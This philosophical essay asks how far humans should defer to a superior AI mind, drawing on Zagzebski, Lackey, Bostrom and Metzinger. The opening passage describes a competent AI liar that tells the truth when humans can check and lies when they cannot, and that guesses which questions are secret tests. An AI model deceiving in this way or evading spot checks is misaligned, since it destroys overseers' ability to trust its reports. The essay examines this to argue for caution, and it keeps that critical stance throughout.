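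A good track record is weaker evidence of honesty than of competence, because a competent liar would tell the truth whenever humans could check and lie only when they couldn't. Humans might catch such a liar by mixing in questions whose answers they secretly knew. If one question in ten was of this kind and the liar couldn't tell which, its chance of telling 50 lies without being caught would be about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). But a superior mind might be very good at guessing which answers humans know.

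Some false predictions are not lies. God announced through a prophet that Nineveh would be destroyed in forty days, and it wasn't. Descartes said this was a threat whose outcome depended on a condition. A superior mind might similarly predict that an ocean current will collapse, and people might act on the prediction and prevent it. The prediction would then count as a failure in the mind's record, although the mind had been competent and honest.

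### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Even if humans have good evidence that a superior mind is competent and honest, they still have to decide what to do with their own reasons when it disagrees with them. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons for and against a claim, not be added to them. She adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On her account, someone counts as an authority for people who conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by adopting that person's belief than by trying to work the matter out themselves.

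The main argument for deferring to an authority is that people do worse when they overrule him. Suppose an authority is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, and a woman who consults him is right about 70 per cent. If she always accepts his answer, she will also be right 90 per cent of the time. If she overrules him whenever she feels strongly, she will probably do worse, unless he is usually wrong in those cases.

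The alternative is to treat the authority's belief as very strong evidence and weigh it with the rest. If the two of them make their mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely at the start, his belief is worth odds of 9 to 1 and hers is worth odds of 7 to 3. The chance that he is right is then:

- **when she agrees with him:** 63 ÷ (63 + 3) ≈ 95 per cent
- **when she disagrees with him:** 27 ÷ (27 + 7) ≈ 79 per cent

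She should accept his answer in both cases, as Zagzebski recommends. But by keeping her own opinion in the calculation, she learns which of his answers most need a second look. If she had replaced her reasons with his, she would have been 90 per cent sure every time.

Zagzebski could answer that the authority and the woman are rarely independent. If the authority has already considered everything the woman knows, her opinion may add nothing, and counting it would be like counting the guru's followers. This is more plausible when the gap between them is larger, because a superior mind would probably have thought of nearly every objection humans could raise.

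Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), objected that replacing our own reasons with an authority's belief leaves us defenceless when the authority is badly wrong. Suppose the leader of a religious community has given a follower good advice for years, and then tells him that outsiders don't feel pain. The follower has excellent reasons to reject this, but on Zagzebski's view the leader's belief has replaced them. Lackey later made the same objection using the example of predatory experts, who exploit people's trust to do harm. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers whose opinions we assess along with everything else we know.

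Zagzebski can reply that the follower should stop regarding the leader as an authority. On her view, the follower's own reasons no longer count directly for or against the claim about outsiders, but they can still count against the leader. This reply is reasonable, but it brings her view much closer to Lackey's, because the follower has to keep using his own reasons to assess whether any of the leader's claims is implausible enough to discredit the leader.

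The two views would usually give the same advice about a superior mind. If it was right 99.9 per cent of the time, a human opinion that was right 60 per cent of the time would make almost no difference. The views differ most when humans are extremely sure. Someone who has seen outsiders cry out in pain may be more reliable about whether outsiders feel pain than the authority usually is, and an average over all questions does not show this.

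Zagzebski's test for authority also has a gap, because it compares the authority only with the person who defers. Suppose ten theories compete to explain something, and a superior mind picks the right one 30 per cent of the time while humans manage 15 per cent. Humans who have to choose a theory should choose the mind's. But its choice is still probably wrong, so they should not believe it. They can defer to the mind about which theory is best and still suspend judgement about whether it is true.

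### Deferring about what matters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference, which holds that we should defer to a future superintelligence's opinion "whenever feasible" because its beliefs would "probably, on most topics" be more likely than ours to be true. He was discussing which values to give such a mind. People in the past confidently held moral views that now seem terrible, and we may be making similar mistakes, so he thought it might be wiser to let a superintelligence work out what is right than to give it our own moral opinions.

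The principle's qualifications matter. Humans can't defer to an opinion unless they know what it is, so deference isn't feasible if the mind might be lying. And "most topics" may not include ethics. The mind's record in mathematics and science would show that it could reason well from premises, but moral disagreements are often about the premises themselves. Bostrom could reply that superior reasoning would also help the mind notice confused or inconsistent premises, which seems right, but two moral theories can both be free of confusion and still contradict each other.

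Thomas Metzinger described a case that puts the principle under more strain in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism* (2017). He imagined a superintelligence that knows more than humans about everything, including ethics, and truly wants what is best for them. People have come to accept it as a moral authority. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. It ought to reduce suffering instead of trying to create as much happiness as possible.
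2. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
3. So it would be in the best interest of all future conscious beings on Earth not to exist.
4. Humans can't accept this because evolution has given them a powerful bias in favour of existing.

Metzinger wanted people to consider whether a mind could share our values, reason better than we do, and reach a conclusion we find unbearable. He did not predict that this would happen.

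On Zagzebski's view, a person who had accepted the mind as an authority on ethics should apparently replace all her reasons for thinking life worthwhile with its verdict. On Lackey's, she could treat the verdict as advice and examine the reasoning. She would then find that the conclusion depends mostly on the first step. Nobody can suffer from not existing or enjoy it, so the third step follows only if preventing suffering matters much more than allowing happiness. She doesn't need superhuman intelligence to see that this is where she disagrees with the mind, though seeing it doesn't prove her right.

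The fourth step of the scenario explains away the most obvious objection, which is that the conclusion horrifies people. If evolution would have made them horrified whether or not the conclusion was true, their horror is no evidence against it, just as Roxanne's agreement with her petrol gauge was no evidence that the gauge worked. But this doesn't make the conclusion any more likely to be true, and it doesn't discredit every reason people have for rejecting it. A woman who thinks her life has contained more joy than misery may be biased, but she is also drawing on her memories of it. And a mind that wanted to mislead people could dismiss anything they said by calling them biased.

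Humans would also have to consider what else might make a mind announce such a thing. Suppose that beforehand they give the conclusion a 1 per cent chance of being true. Independently, they think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mind has some fault, in its values or its honesty, that would lead it to announce the conclusion anyway. If it would make the announcement in either case and not otherwise, the chance that the conclusion is true rises to

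0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.50.

But the chance that the mind is faulty also rises to about 50 per cent, for the same reason. The more outrageous the claim, the more the announcement is evidence that the mind is faulty rather than that the claim is true.

Even people who thought the mind was probably right would not have to do what it recommended. Metzinger's superintelligence could object that every year of delay brings more suffering, and if its argument is correct, delay does real harm. But people who waited could look for mistakes in the argument, or ask other minds to, and still act on it later. If they acted at once and the argument was wrong, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
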